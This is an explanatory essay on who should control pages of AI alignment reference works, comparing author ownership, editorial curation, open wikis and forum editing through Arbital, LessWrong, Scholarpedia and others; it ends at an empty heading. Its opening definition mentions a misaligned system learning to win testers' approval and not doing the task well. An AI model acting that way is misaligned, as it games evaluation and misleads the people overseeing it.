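# Who should have authority over the pages of an AI alignment reference work: authors, editors, open contributors or forum users

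## What authority over a reference page means, and why alignment is a hard case

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals, preferences or ethical principles that the people behind them intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, for instance by learning to win its testers' approval instead of doing the task well. A reference work is a text that people consult rather than read through, such as an encyclopedia, glossary or handbook. Several alignment reference works are wikis, which are websites that readers can edit.

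AI alignment needs reference works more than most fields do. According to *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), its researchers share their ideas across many media for the sake of speed, which makes the field so opaque that young researchers struggle to enter it. A good entry saves a newcomer weeks of searching. It also shapes what the newcomer takes to be settled, so people argue about who should control it.

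### Four powers

Control of an entry consists of four powers, which different people can hold: writing the page, changing it afterwards, settling disputes over wording, and deciding what counts as evidence. The group allowed to change a page can be much larger than the group that writes it. Decisions about evidence include whether a blog post by a well-known researcher can support a sentence, or only a paper that a journal has reviewed.

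In practice, the power to edit a page and the power to settle disputes about it can belong to different people. On LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, each tag groups posts on one topic and has its own descriptive page. Any user may edit that page, but the site's *Tagging FAQ* gives the LessWrong team the final say over the text.

An alignment journal announced in 2026 would divide authority over a paper's page between the paper's authors and a reviewer. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* proposes that the authors write one abstract and the reviewer write a second, with caveats and weaknesses, for the same page. The authors need not endorse the reviewer's abstract. They can argue for changes and, if they lose the argument, withdraw the paper, but they cannot rewrite it themselves.

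A commenter on *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* called deciding which edits to accept the central problem of any wiki. That decision includes both changing a page and settling disputes about it. The power to decide which sources count as evidence gets less attention but may matter more, because a rule that excludes one side's best source can decide a dispute before it starts.

### Four designs

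Under author ownership, the person who writes a page controls what it says. The nearest example is Arbital, a site for explanations of mathematics and alignment that its makers discontinued in 2017. Arbital let the owner of a page choose which group of users could edit it.

Under editorial curation, appointed editors choose the writers and approve the text. AI Safety Info, the question-and-answer site at AISafety.info, has paid editors as well as volunteers.

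Open editing under sourcing rules lets anyone edit, and the contributors settle disputes by rules about published sources. Wikipedia is the example everybody knows.

In forum editing, the users of a discussion site write and sort its reference pages under its moderators. LessWrong works this way, as does the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, where an entry in the EA Wiki is both an article and a tag. Users of such sites have karma, a score based on other users' votes that determines how much their own votes count.

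| Design | Who writes | Who may change the text | Who settles disputes | Who decides what counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author ownership | Any author, on a page of their own | The author, and anyone the author admits | The author | The author |
| Editorial curation | Writers whom the editors choose | Writers, with the editors' approval | The editors | The editors |
| Open editing under sourcing rules | Anyone | Anyone | Contributors, by applying the rules | Contributors as a body, through general rules about sources |
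| Forum editing | Any user | Any user | The moderators | Users and moderators, case by case |

Real sites don't fit the table neatly. Arbital let page owners restrict editing, but in its guide for new contributors, mostly writers on mathematics, it warned that the pages they create "are not yours to control".

Researchers have also studied some designs far more than others. In *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, Hill and Shaw (2020) found more than 6,000 scholarly publications with Wikipedia's name in the title. Alignment reference works are small and young, and there is far less research on them, so much of the evidence for comparing the designs has to come from general encyclopedias.

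### Why alignment strains all of them

Evidence from general encyclopedias should be applied to alignment with care, partly because very few people know the subject well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety, the wider field to which alignment belongs, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy. These figures are rough, since they rest on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, plus what the post's author calls an intuitive guess. One commenter argued from the pattern of past revisions that the current count could be 50 to 100 percent too low.

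Even twice that number would be a small pool from which to draw every writer, checker and referee for every topic. Some topics have almost nobody working on them. The post's table lists only three active organizations, with eight full-time workers in total, in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. There are also university and independent researchers, but there might still be only a few dozen people competent to judge a serious dispute about a page on that subject, and many of them know each other.

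Their time is also expensive. The journal's founders intend to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper because, according to *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, expert attention is scarce and existing venues mostly don't reward it. A reference page needs time from the same people and usually has no money to pay them.

Many of these experts also have a stake in a page's content. A table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts about 90 of roughly 600 technical workers, or 15 percent, at four companies that build AI models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta). Readers of the post thought this was too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. The person best able to explain how a company trains its models, or how well its safety tests work, often works for that company.

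The same worry came up in the comments on *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*, where managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced the new journal. A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered to fund it. The answer was that the journal would at least need a disclosure on every paper by an employee of the company and rules to keep editors and reviewers unbiased, and that the arrangement would still look suspect.

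A panel without company employees would still not be neutral, because researchers outside the companies have staked years of work, and often their reputations, on particular views of how dangerous advanced AI is and which research helps. Another commenter on the journal, who disclaimed expertise in the field, recalled accusations that people promoting AI's abilities report their successes selectively and that safety researchers pick out the most alarming failures. This is hearsay, but it describes a real difficulty in choosing an impartial editor.

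People in the field disagree about which work deserves attention. A newcomer who compiled a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers concluded in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that most were not substantive and that their authors were mainly playing an academic game. Many academics would presumably say something similar about forum posts.

Those forum posts are a large part of the primary literature. About half of the respondents to a 2022 survey cited in *Unintentional AI safety research* regarded the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, as their main platform for sharing research. Only about 50 to 100 members could post there directly, according to an older Alignment Forum page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which described them as researchers at a short list of companies and institutes, and their collaborators.

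Current papers still rely on informal sources. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites several posts from Anthropic's alignment blog, one from the research group Redwood Research's blog, a newsletter essay, and a "shortform" entry (a brief, informal forum note). It also cites a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum.

Much of this material has not had journal-style review. Preprints (papers posted online before formal review), company reports and forum posts do get comments, and a few get intense scrutiny. But the feedback is very uneven, as the journal's founders complain, and all but the most popular work often goes without deep expert review. Reviewers at traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature or the problems that motivate it.

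This makes it hard for whoever holds the power over evidence to choose a rule. Admitting only reviewed publications excludes much of what alignment researchers have written, sometimes including the original statement of the idea that the page is about. If forum posts are admitted too, someone has to judge them one by one, and the people qualified to do that are the same few hundred, with the same employers and commitments.

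Findings also go out of date quickly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence, wrote in October 2025 that a yearly publication could not keep pace with a field where significant changes take months and sometimes weeks. He was introducing the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one of a series of shorter reports that his team began to issue between full editions for this reason. More than 100 experts and a secretariat support that team. Most reference works on alignment have neither, and a volunteer who wrote an accurate page last spring may not know that it is now wrong.

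### Three kinds of statement

Not everything on a page goes out of date at that rate or causes the same disputes, so it helps to separate definitions, dated experimental results, and contested arguments or forecasts.

A definition gives the meaning of a term. For example, an AI system is corrigible if it lets its developers correct it after they discover that they gave it the wrong values. People argue about definitions. MacKinlay and Riedel call "AI alignment" a broad and often contested label, and a reader of *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* objected that the term properly covers only matching an AI's values to human ones, so "theoretical AI safety" would describe the journal better. But a writer can usually defuse such arguments by stating which meaning the page uses and noting the others.

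A dated experimental result reports what somebody measured, on which systems and when. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The report came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025. A figure that at least tripled in one year is unlikely to stay the same through the next. It remains correct as a statement about 2025, but it will mislead readers if an editor drops the date. The compiler of the paper database complains of researchers who make this mistake, presenting work on models more than a year old as though it described the current state of things.

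The last kind, the contested claim, is harder because neither stipulating a meaning nor adding a date will fix it. Informed people in the field still disagree about such a claim after hearing each other's arguments. The obvious example is how difficult alignment will be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites a work titled *Alignment is not solved, but is increasingly looking solvable*. The two titles would lead a reader to rather different levels of worry, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since the first concerns the plan to have AI systems do alignment research.

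Page editors also have to handle forecasts that no experiment available today can settle. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. They also describe the evidence on risks as uneven. It is now robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, but the evidence on dangers that depend on future abilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A single page titled "Risks from AI" would therefore have to include both measured results and contested arguments.

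Definitions and substantive claims often appear in adjacent sentences. The recommended reading list in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* summarizes corrigibility in two sentences. The first gives a definition close to the one above. The second calls corrigibility "an unnatural property to build into an agent", which is a substantive claim about how minds work. A well-informed reader could reject that claim while accepting the definition entirely.

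A design may suit one of these kinds of statement and fail another. A definition needs a writer who understands the term exactly, and once it is right it may stand for years. An experimental result needs someone who will check it again in six months, which is dull work that requires reliability more than brilliance. For a contested claim, it is hard to decide how much space each side gets and who describes it, and the people who understand the arguments best have usually picked a side already.

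## The case for giving each page to its author

Even on Arbital, authors never had complete control of their pages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher who had earlier founded LessWrong, designed the site with Alexei Andreev, who programmed it. Many people contributed, but Yudkowsky alone wrote about a quarter of a million words, mostly on alignment-related subjects, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

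### Who could do what on Arbital

At first, only invited users could edit or comment on Arbital pages. Yudkowsky explained in *Solving online explanations* that this was because the site didn't yet have karma thresholds or other features for managing a crowd. Arbital later opened registration and sorted users into groups with increasing powers. Its page on these groups describes the mathematics domain, a section of the site with its own reviewers, so it is weaker evidence about how the alignment pages worked.

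On Arbital, anyone with an account could create a page, edit it directly, and suggest edits to any other page. A new page was "unlisted", meaning it belonged to no domain. To get it into the mathematics domain, the author published it, submitted it, and waited for a reviewer to approve it or leave comments. According to Arbital's instructions for submitting pages, authors who had submitted enough good pages became members of the domain and could skip the review.

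Users who consistently made good edits could become "trusted users". They could then publish changes directly to any unlocked mathematics page, though they could still ask someone to check their work first.

The reviewers above them were volunteers who approved or rejected incoming edits and submitted pages, promoted people to trusted user, and graded pages on a scale from Stub up to A-Class. Arbital expected them to have enough expertise to know when to ask for a second opinion, but not to be authorities on everything they checked. The arbiters, at the top, settled disputes, chose new reviewers, and decided which pages deserved the two highest grades.

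A mathematician who wrote a page on logarithms could edit it freely, but so could every trusted user, and an arbiter could overrule them all. The mathematics domain was closer to curation by volunteer editors than to author ownership.

Arbital put ownership in the page settings, where the owner chose what the site's guide to pages called the page's "edit group". *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) describes how a group could also own pages, and its members could then edit most of them. The owner couldn't stop people outside the group from proposing edits, but could refuse the edits they proposed.

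Arbital's written norms gave authors less control than its software did. Eric Bruylant, who wrote the warning about control in the site's guide for contributors, added that authors' opinions were always worth hearing and that their original text would stay in the edit history. A proposed policy, which Arbital may never have adopted, went a little further. Writers would have had to justify any departure from a guideline, and they wouldn't automatically win the argument, because they didn't own the public pages they had created. Authors also released their text under a license that let anyone reuse it with attribution.

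Labels gave authors some softer protection. On Arbital, a "Work in progress" tag meant that other people should check with the active editor before making major changes. The "Opinion page" tag marked a page as representing one position, often a single author's, and not necessarily balanced.

### Lenses and likes

Yudkowsky's main complaint about existing wikis concerned readers more than authors. Programmers, high school students and mathematicians need different explanations of the same topic, because one that suits some of them will confuse or bore the others. He argued that Wikipedia can't easily offer all three because it keeps the number of pages low so that people can find a topic by searching for its obvious name. Arbital addressed this with lenses, which are alternative pages on the same topic, shown as tabs beside the main page. In Andreev's example, the main page explains derivatives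 with limits and formal notation, and a lens explains them with tangents and plenty of pictures.

This arrangement let authors write in their own way. Arbital's guide to authoring advised them to start with the version they found most fun to write, since somebody could add a drier or more technical one later. It also advised them to keep the number of versions down.

A lens could replace the main page too. In an example from Arbital's rules for lenses, a rambling page about a television series has 150 likes but is beyond repair. A user writes a new lens, which collects 200 likes in a week and soon becomes the primary one. For small improvements, users were supposed to edit the existing page rather than write a new lens.

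Under the same rules, disagreement was no reason to create a lens. For example, a reader who rejected a page's conclusion about the cause of global warming could use the site's voting feature or write a separate page, but was not supposed to attach that page as a lens.

LessWrong brought lenses back when it imported Arbital's public pages in February 2025, but described them differently, as "Opinionated tabs!" Its users disagreed about what that meant. One commenter took a lens to be a particular person's view of a topic, and another replied that lenses were versions for different audiences, such as machine learning programmers and ordinary readers. Arbital's rules allowed a beginner's version of a page, since it doesn't compete with the expert's version. They didn't allow a tab that contradicted the main text, which would put two positions under one heading.

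LessWrong also changed how readers rate pages. Users could previously vote on individual revisions, which was meant to reward good edits but "didn't quite work out", according to the import post. They can now like a page or any of its lenses, and everyone can see who liked what. A like has the same weight as the user's strong vote, the heavier of the site's two kinds of vote.

These likes determine the order of the Concepts page, which is LessWrong's index of topics. A page's position depends on the best-liked version of it:

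score of a page = the highest score among its main text and its lenses

Suppose page A has a main text with a score of 30 and a lens with a score of 50, while page B has a main text with a score of 40 and no lenses. LessWrong ranks each page by its highest score, so A appears above B even though readers preferred B's main text. If LessWrong ranked pages by their main text alone, B would come first. If it added the scores, A would count as 80, and a topic could climb the index by accumulating mediocre versions. Under the actual rule, a page with three versions scoring 30 each still ranks below a page with one version scoring 40.

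The rule suits author ownership because one person's excellent version can raise a whole topic's position, and a weak lens doesn't lower it. However, a reader who follows the link to page A may start on the main text, which scored 30, because the lens that gave the page its high position is on a different tab.

It is also unclear what likes measure. Andreev wanted users to like pages that did their job well, even if they disagreed with them. His example was a long, well-referenced post arguing that humans don't cause global warming. No software can enforce that distinction. Soon after the import, the scores mostly reflected very few people. A commenter explained that much of the total came from when they and Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, went through the list. One tag with 136 posts had a score of zero and took many clicks to reach, though any user who thought it important could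 have raised it with a like.

LessWrong welcomes edits, especially to stubs and other incomplete pages, but the import post set "a substantially higher bar" for edits to high-quality Arbital pages, particularly those in a single author's voice. The post doesn't define the bar, but the LessWrong team presumably applies it, since the team has the final say over wiki text. This preserves the author's words but gives the author no authority, whereas Arbital's page settings allowed authors to own their pages. LessWrong's approach may be sensible for pages whose authors no longer maintain them.

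### What an author's control protects

The best argument for author ownership is that some explanations span several pages that have to fit together. One of Yudkowsky's pages replaces the vague phrase "smarter than you" with a stricter idea he calls efficiency. An agent is efficient, relative to you, if it never makes a mistake that you could have predicted. Another page applies this idea to the question of whether a corporation is a superintelligence. If an editor softened the definition to "rarely makes a mistake", the change would look harmless, and perhaps even more accurate, but it would break the argument on the second page. The editor may never have read that page, while an author responsible for both would probably notice the problem.

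Yudkowsky seems to have worked with this in mind. According to Arbital's authoring guide, he often found it helpful to write the basic pages before those that depended on them, because he then knew what he had already explained. Editors who each see only one page can't easily do the same. The commenter on the import post who called deciding which edits to accept the central problem of any wiki also complained that everything on a wiki tends to read as if a committee wrote it. The commenter hoped that lenses would allow more individual authorship.

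Authors also get credit for their work, which they may need as motivation. Andreev, Arbital's programmer, concluded in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that most people wouldn't do the extra work of building detailed, explicit arguments with others, especially without their names attached. This is one founder's judgment after a disappointing project, but he had spent years trying to recruit such people.

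Arbital gave authors karma when readers liked their pages. On LessWrong, page likes don't affect anyone's karma, so a contributor's reward is mostly having their name on the page. Even that credit was hard to see when the import launched, because user profiles listed every wiki edit separately. One commenter wanted a simple list of the articles a person had worked on, but there wasn't one.

A signed page also gives readers someone to hold responsible for mistakes. If a sentence on a shared page is wrong, readers may have to search the edit history to find out who wrote it, and the current editors may feel no need to defend it. An author with a reputation in the field has a reason to fix an error that a critic points out. That reason is weaker if the author has lost interest, and concern for reputation may even discourage a correction if admitting the error would be embarrassing. Arbital lasted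 only a few years, so its record can't settle whether signed pages get corrected sooner.

The case is stronger for minority views. Arbital's *learning from Wikipedia* argued that checking statements against reliable sources works well for the population of a country but doesn't help with unsettled topics, and that all settled science was once uncertain. In a field as small as alignment, a view may have only three or four supporters, whose argument takes several thousand words. They might get one paragraph on a shared page, possibly written by someone who thinks they are wrong, but on their own page they can state the whole argument, including the premises that other people usually leave out. Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility is an unnatural property to build into an agent is a good candidate for its own page, since a one-sentence summary gives a skeptical reader almost no reason to believe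 it.

Lenses also make it easier to propose a large change. The same commenter described experts who read a Wikipedia page on their own subject and think they could write a much better one. Writing it would take a lot of effort, and the editor who wrote the old page is likely to be attached to it and argue for restoring it. With lenses, the expert can write an alternative without changing the existing page. If readers prefer the new version, it can eventually replace the old one.

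This seems better than fighting over which text to keep. But it moves the decision from editors to readers, who may like a lens for its clarity without being able to tell whether it is correct.

### The danger of an empty wiki

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who used to edit Wikipedia, thinks that wikis with parallel versions usually fail. In *Proposal: Hybridizing Forums/Wikis*, which predates the Arbital import, Branwen describes how this has happened many times. People become frustrated because minority views don't get a fair hearing on Wikipedia, which requires consensus. They start a wiki where everyone can have their own version of an entry, but hardly anyone uses it.

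A new wiki attracts very little editing, and parallel versions divide that little further. Each version then has too little content to be useful, its author abandons it, and eventually the whole wiki fails. Branwen gives Arbital as an example. On this account, successful wikis have one central text that a small group maintains. For example, a few devoted fans write most of a wiki about a game or a series, and the moderators of a Reddit forum write the wiki attached to it.

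This is an experienced observer's impression, not backed by a count of wikis that succeeded and failed under each design. Branwen knows of no wiki without a consensus page that really succeeded, but also says that every other attempt to replace Wikipedia has failed, so parallel versions can't be the whole explanation for their failure. Arbital isn't a clean test either, because it had too few writers for any version of a page and its rules discouraged the rival accounts Branwen has in mind.

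Still, alignment probably can't avoid dividing a small supply of effort. If only a few dozen people can competently judge a page on agent foundations, three versions of that page will leave each with very few people to write and check it. The commenter who defended lenses conceded something similar, adding that lenses help only once people care about a site's wiki.

LessWrong's revival of lenses could provide a better test, but there is little evidence so far. On one imported page, *More about Arbital* by Andreev and Yudkowsky, readers preferred a lens to the main text. The tab about Wikipedia has a score of 12, apparently from likes, while the main tab has 4. But the main page dates from 2016, and its tabs cover different parts of a subject instead of giving competing accounts of it. It is unclear whether LessWrong's users have written many new lenses since February 2025. A few popular old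 ones wouldn't refute Branwen's prediction, which is about what happens when a site relies on people to keep writing and maintaining parallel versions.

### A shared page with signed entries below it

Branwen doesn't want LessWrong to rely on consensus pages alone. People contribute to the site largely for personal reasons, and writing an anonymous summary that everyone can accept isn't very rewarding. Branwen stopped editing Wikipedia partly because other editors kept removing interesting quotations and amusing details.

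The proposal is therefore a hybrid. Each topic would have a consensus page that works like a normal wiki page, where anyone can make edits and others can revert them. Below it, each user could add one signed entry that only they could edit. An entry might criticize the consensus page, collect links, or argue for a different definition of the term. The site could sort entries by length, date or karma, although Branwen would hide the karma scores and use them only for ranking.

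Branwen expects most users to edit the consensus page and to use their own entries for things another editor might remove. They would occasionally move material from an entry to the consensus page if nobody objected. Each entry would have a fixed address that its user could link to from comments and posts, and the software would collect those links automatically. Someone could build a substantial article this way without deciding to start one. If it works, the design would keep the main advantage of author ownership while still concentrating most of the effort on the consensus page.

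The proposal was a reply to Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team and had been wondering how to get more regularly updated reference writing onto the site. He objected that it didn't address who decides the list of topics. People who keep personal wikis divide up a subject in their own way, which is part of what makes those wikis valuable. He thought collaborative wikis tend to thrive where the divisions are obvious and decay where they aren't. A video game's developers have already programmed its enemies, levels and attack patterns, so the editors of its wiki can copy that structure.

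Alignment has no such ready-made structure. "Context disaster", an Arbital page that LessWrong recommends, is about whether a system that behaves well in one setting, such as training, will still do so in another. The import post gives "misgeneralization" as the current term for this. An author can keep the older name and any distinctions it was meant to draw, but the editors of a shared work have to decide whether the two names refer to one topic or two, which affects what both pages can cover.

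Branwen answered that a signed entry doesn't need a consensus page above it. A researcher who posts as TurnTrout, for example, could create an entry called "Reward is not the optimization target" and use it to organize posts on that idea. If the phrase became common jargon, someone could copy the entry into a new consensus page that anyone could edit, and the original would remain as a historical document.

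This answers part of the objection, since authors could add whatever topics they liked. But somebody would still have to decide when one author's term had come into general use, or what to do when two authors divided the same subject into different topics. Branwen accepts that the result might be messy and expects administrators to clean it up, sometimes by editing or deleting entries whose authors have left or won't cooperate. An author's control would depend on remaining active and on reasonably good terms with the administrators.

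LessWrong's lenses partly resemble these entries, but the import post doesn't reserve a lens for its author. The import also didn't give users control over how topics are arranged. Users can create pages, but a commenter confirmed at the time that only administrators could put pages into categories.

### Whether readers would accept one author's work

A reference work can be coherent and well written and still fail if people suspect it represents only its author. Arbital's founders worried about this from early on. They intended the site to be mainly about AI safety, but Andreev recalled that they thought a site with only AI safety content, most of it by Yudkowsky, wouldn't be widely used or have its content widely accepted. They therefore later concentrated on mathematics, where readers can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

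By 2018 Andreev had changed his mind. He thought AI safety had become more respectable, as had the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. If he worked on the problem again, he would return to the original plan of an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety. He now thought the main obstacles were a lack of good content and a lack of people reading it.

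His change of mind answers only half of the original worry. The subject had become more respectable, but readers might still not accept one person's account of it. This is a particular difficulty with Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists. A researcher who thinks he is badly wrong about the danger might trust his definition of corrigibility and still refuse to send students to his page on it. The founders switched to another subject before testing how serious this problem was.

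The LessWrong team has since offered a different explanation for Arbital's small readership. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, published with the 2025 import, suggests that the alignment and mathematics pages by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others were read less than their quality warranted, perhaps because the platform didn't take off. That may well be right, in which case the low readership is weak evidence of how people regard single-author pages. But the judgment comes from the team behind a site that Yudkowsky founded, and the site's regular users are among the readers most likely to trust him. Their approval doesn't show whether a skeptical machine learning researcher or a government official would rely on the same pages.

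## The case for editors and chosen experts

A researcher who distrusts Yudkowsky's account of corrigibility might accept one that an editor commissioned, checked and was free to reject. The value of that assurance depends on who the editors are and what they can make an author do, and general encyclopedias differ widely on both.

### Three encyclopedias

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy began in 1995 and had nearly 1,800 entries by the summer of 2023. Its subject editors normally invite someone to write each entry. According to its *Editorial Information*, people can also propose themselves if they have a doctorate in philosophy or a related discipline and refereed publications on the topic, or if a board member who knows their work vouches for them. Subject editors or outside referees review every entry before publication and may turn down even an invited author.

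Authors in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remain responsible for their entries after publication. Under its *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content*, they typically update an entry every four to five years, or sooner if someone makes a valid criticism. The editor, not the author, decides which criticisms are valid, usually after consulting board members. If the author misses the agreed deadline, the editors can move the entry to the archives until the author revises it.

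Under the same guidelines, an entry should survey the literature neutrally, give each position space in proportion to its place in that literature, and identify controversial claims as controversial. Authors may not use an entry to promote their own work, and the editors check how often authors cite themselves. The bibliography is mainly for refereed publications. Other online material goes in a separate list. The author vouches for its quality, and the subject editors check the choices.

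These rules would fit alignment awkwardly. Yudkowsky has no doctorate, so he could write about his own ideas only if a board member vouched for him. Many of the field's ideas were first stated in forum posts, which would go in the separate list. An alignment encyclopedia could relax both rules, but its editors would then have to judge people and sources individually, without the screening that journals and universities provide.

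Scholarpedia, which the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich founded in 2006, gives authors more power. Its original front page, quoted in Open Access News (2006), described articles by experts whom the editors invited or the public elected. Anonymous reviewers checked each article. Anyone could then propose changes, but they appeared in the approved version only after the article's "curator", typically its author, accepted them.

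The site later made it easier to start an article. Izhikevich (2012), in *New Open Scholarpedia (Encyclopedia of Computational Neuroscience)*, announced that any user could volunteer to write one if at least two existing curators confirmed that the user was the top expert on the topic. He temporarily reduced the requirement to one curator. Students could qualify by co-writing with a famous researcher.

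According to Scholarpedia's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an article passes review if two curators accept it and no editor or invited reviewer rejects it. Acceptances are public, but rejections are anonymous, so a junior reviewer can reject a senior author's article without fear of retaliation. After an article is published, its curator or at least two of its contributors can approve an edit, but the curator has the final say. If a curator resigns, the site elects a new one, according to beSpacific's *Scholarpedia*, which reproduces the encyclopedia's description of itself.

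Scholarpedia also scores its contributors on how well they predict what happens to proposed edits. Those who are wrong more often than right lose the power to approve or reject edits until another of their own edits is accepted. The site calls this "What Would Curator Do?" and presents it as a way for a busy curator's judgment to persist. It probably works well when the curator is right, but on a disputed question, a contributor who correctly thinks the curator is mistaken loses points for acting on that belief.

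Citizendium is closer to an ordinary wiki. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, started it in 2006 to add what its *About/Brief version* calls "gentle expert oversight". Anyone could write for it under their real name. *Collaborative Structuring of Knowledge by Experts and the Public* (Morris and Mietchen, 2010) compares Citizendium's experts to a village elder who walks around a busy marketplace and settles disputes. Morris and Mietchen both contributed to Citizendium, so this is a sympathetic description.

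Expert editors could approve a Citizendium article once it was accurate, unbiased and readable enough. Approval usually took three editors, though one was enough for some pages. The site then kept a stable version for readers to cite and a draft that people could keep improving. The alignment field changes fast, so a stable version might soon be worse than the draft unless editors approved new drafts frequently.

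Experts could also publish under their own names on a page attached to the main article. Citizendium's *Signed Articles* allowed these pieces to express opinions but required them to be reference material, not polemics. Pieces that experts submitted directly had to pass double-blind review, in which the author and reviewer don't know each other's identity. Branwen's proposal for LessWrong has a similar layout but would let every user add a signed entry.

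Morris and Mietchen expected an elected Editorial Council to settle disputes over content. Citizendium adopted a charter with such a council, but its members voted in 2016 to replace the charter and the council with discussion and consensus, as on Wikipedia.

### The scholarly wiki that nobody built

Alignment researchers considered copying Scholarpedia early on. In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012) proposed a site on the dangers of AI where only selected authors could create or edit articles and experts would curate them. The institute's researchers would be the first editors, and most of the writers would be its staff, associates or part-time remote researchers.

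Authors would keep revising their articles in response to comments from experts, without formal peer review. Muehlhauser also wanted most articles to include research that nobody had published, even in a blog post, because he thought most of the research existed only in the heads and private documents of people like Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The wiki's authors would therefore have been creating much of their literature, with colleagues as editors, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia's authors summarize a literature that others have already refereed.

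Muehlhauser gave rough costs for a two-year project:

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Institute staff | 1,920 hours, or 80 a month | $48,000 |
| Remote researchers and writers | $16,000 a month | $384,000 |
| Design, development and hosting | Single estimate | $30,000 |
| Total | | $462,000 |

Muehlhauser listed about 110 example articles, so his proposed budget comes to roughly $4,200 per article. More than 80 percent of the money would have paid writers. He had no hope of doing the job with volunteers alone, because in his experience far fewer than a fifth of the people who offered to help turned out to be useful.

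Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent contributor to LessWrong, suggested using the resources instead to write up the unpublished ideas concisely as posts or papers, add missing topics to the existing LessWrong wiki, and try to turn AI risk into a proper academic discipline, perhaps by holding a conference. He also noticed that Muehlhauser tended in his writing to set out the basics in preparation for "the good stuff" and then stop before reaching it. He didn't want the whole institute to do the same on a larger scale.

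Another commenter preferred to start on the LessWrong wiki but expected a conflict over control, because the institute would want to approve everything in a document that presented its case, and LessWrong's wiki didn't work that way. For instance, users might add criticism that the institute considered silly to the page on Yudkowsky. If the institute removed it, people might read too much into the removal.

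The institute largely followed Wei Dai's second suggestion. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki*, posted that November, credited him with the idea and thanked eleven people who had created or greatly expanded pages. The project's manager had put content ahead of presentation and hoped that LessWrong's users would polish the text. One reader asked whether anyone was watching the pages in case style edits made them less accurate.

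The post described this work as preparation for the more ambitious scholarly wiki, but the institute apparently never built that wiki. Years later, a commenter on the original proposal asked why nobody had built it. We therefore can't know from this episode whether selected authors and expert curators would have produced a better reference work. It does suggest that the institute could get many of the pages it wanted by organizing writers, without controlling every later edit.

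### Curated works on alignment today

AISafety.info chooses its editors by looking at their work. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started the site. Its answers begin as shared documents. In 2023, according to *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, anyone could suggest changes to any document. Writers could ask for direct editing access to their own drafts and earn access to all the others. Writers asked a reviewer to check each finished answer before it went on the site.

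The fellowship paid up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. Applicants spent the preceding weeks writing answers and commenting on each other's drafts. The organizers looked for consistently good content and helpful feedback, which they measured partly by the "stamps" of approval that contributors gave one another. This seems a sensible way to find competent editors in a field where credentials are a poor guide, although people who already agree may find each other's feedback more helpful.

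By October 2023, after two rounds of the fellowship, the site had 280 published answers and hundreds more in draft. It still pays some of its editors, and the EA Forum's wiki had a paid editor for a time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had a much larger and more formal group of advisers. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including the European Union and the United Nations, nominated people to its Expert Advisory Panel. The British government had asked Bengio to chair the project, and he led a separate team of writers. The report lists its contributors with their affiliations. The panel commented on drafts, but the chair and the writers had full discretion over the content, so the governments that nominated panel members could not dictate the text.

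At the other extreme, a single organization runs the Longterm Wiki, which launched in 2025 and had about 550 pages by February 2026. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute leads it. In its description of itself, the Longterm Wiki is "not community wiki" but a tool to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where to put money and time. It is curation with machines doing much of the editorial work. The operator sets the scope and gives pages an update schedule, and the wiki's software can create, improve and grade them. (Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's models write, applies machine writing to general knowledge.)

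On Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's AI model Claude grades substantive pages on six dimensions, such as rigor and completeness, and the software combines the grades into a score out of 100. *About This Wiki* forbids setting a score by hand. This prevents an editor from quietly promoting a favorite page, but the operator still chooses the dimensions and their weights. Claude also rates pages about AI companies, presumably including Anthropic.

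The scale is supposed to be harsh, with 7 out of 10 or more counting as exceptional. The wiki's page about itself scored at least 7 on four of the six dimensions, and 63 overall. But that page's record of its links mislabels Wikipedia's article on AI safety as "Anthropic 2024 paper". The automatic checks that the wiki describes can miss a false label like this, because they cover things like formatting, broken links and whether a score came from the grading software.

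The wiki lists "single editorial voice" among its limitations and warns that it may reflect a particular worldview. It tries to address this by stating its opinions openly and keeping a database of where about 30 experts stand on about 50 key uncertainties. But whoever compiles the database also chooses the experts and decides how to phrase the uncertainties.

### What good editors add

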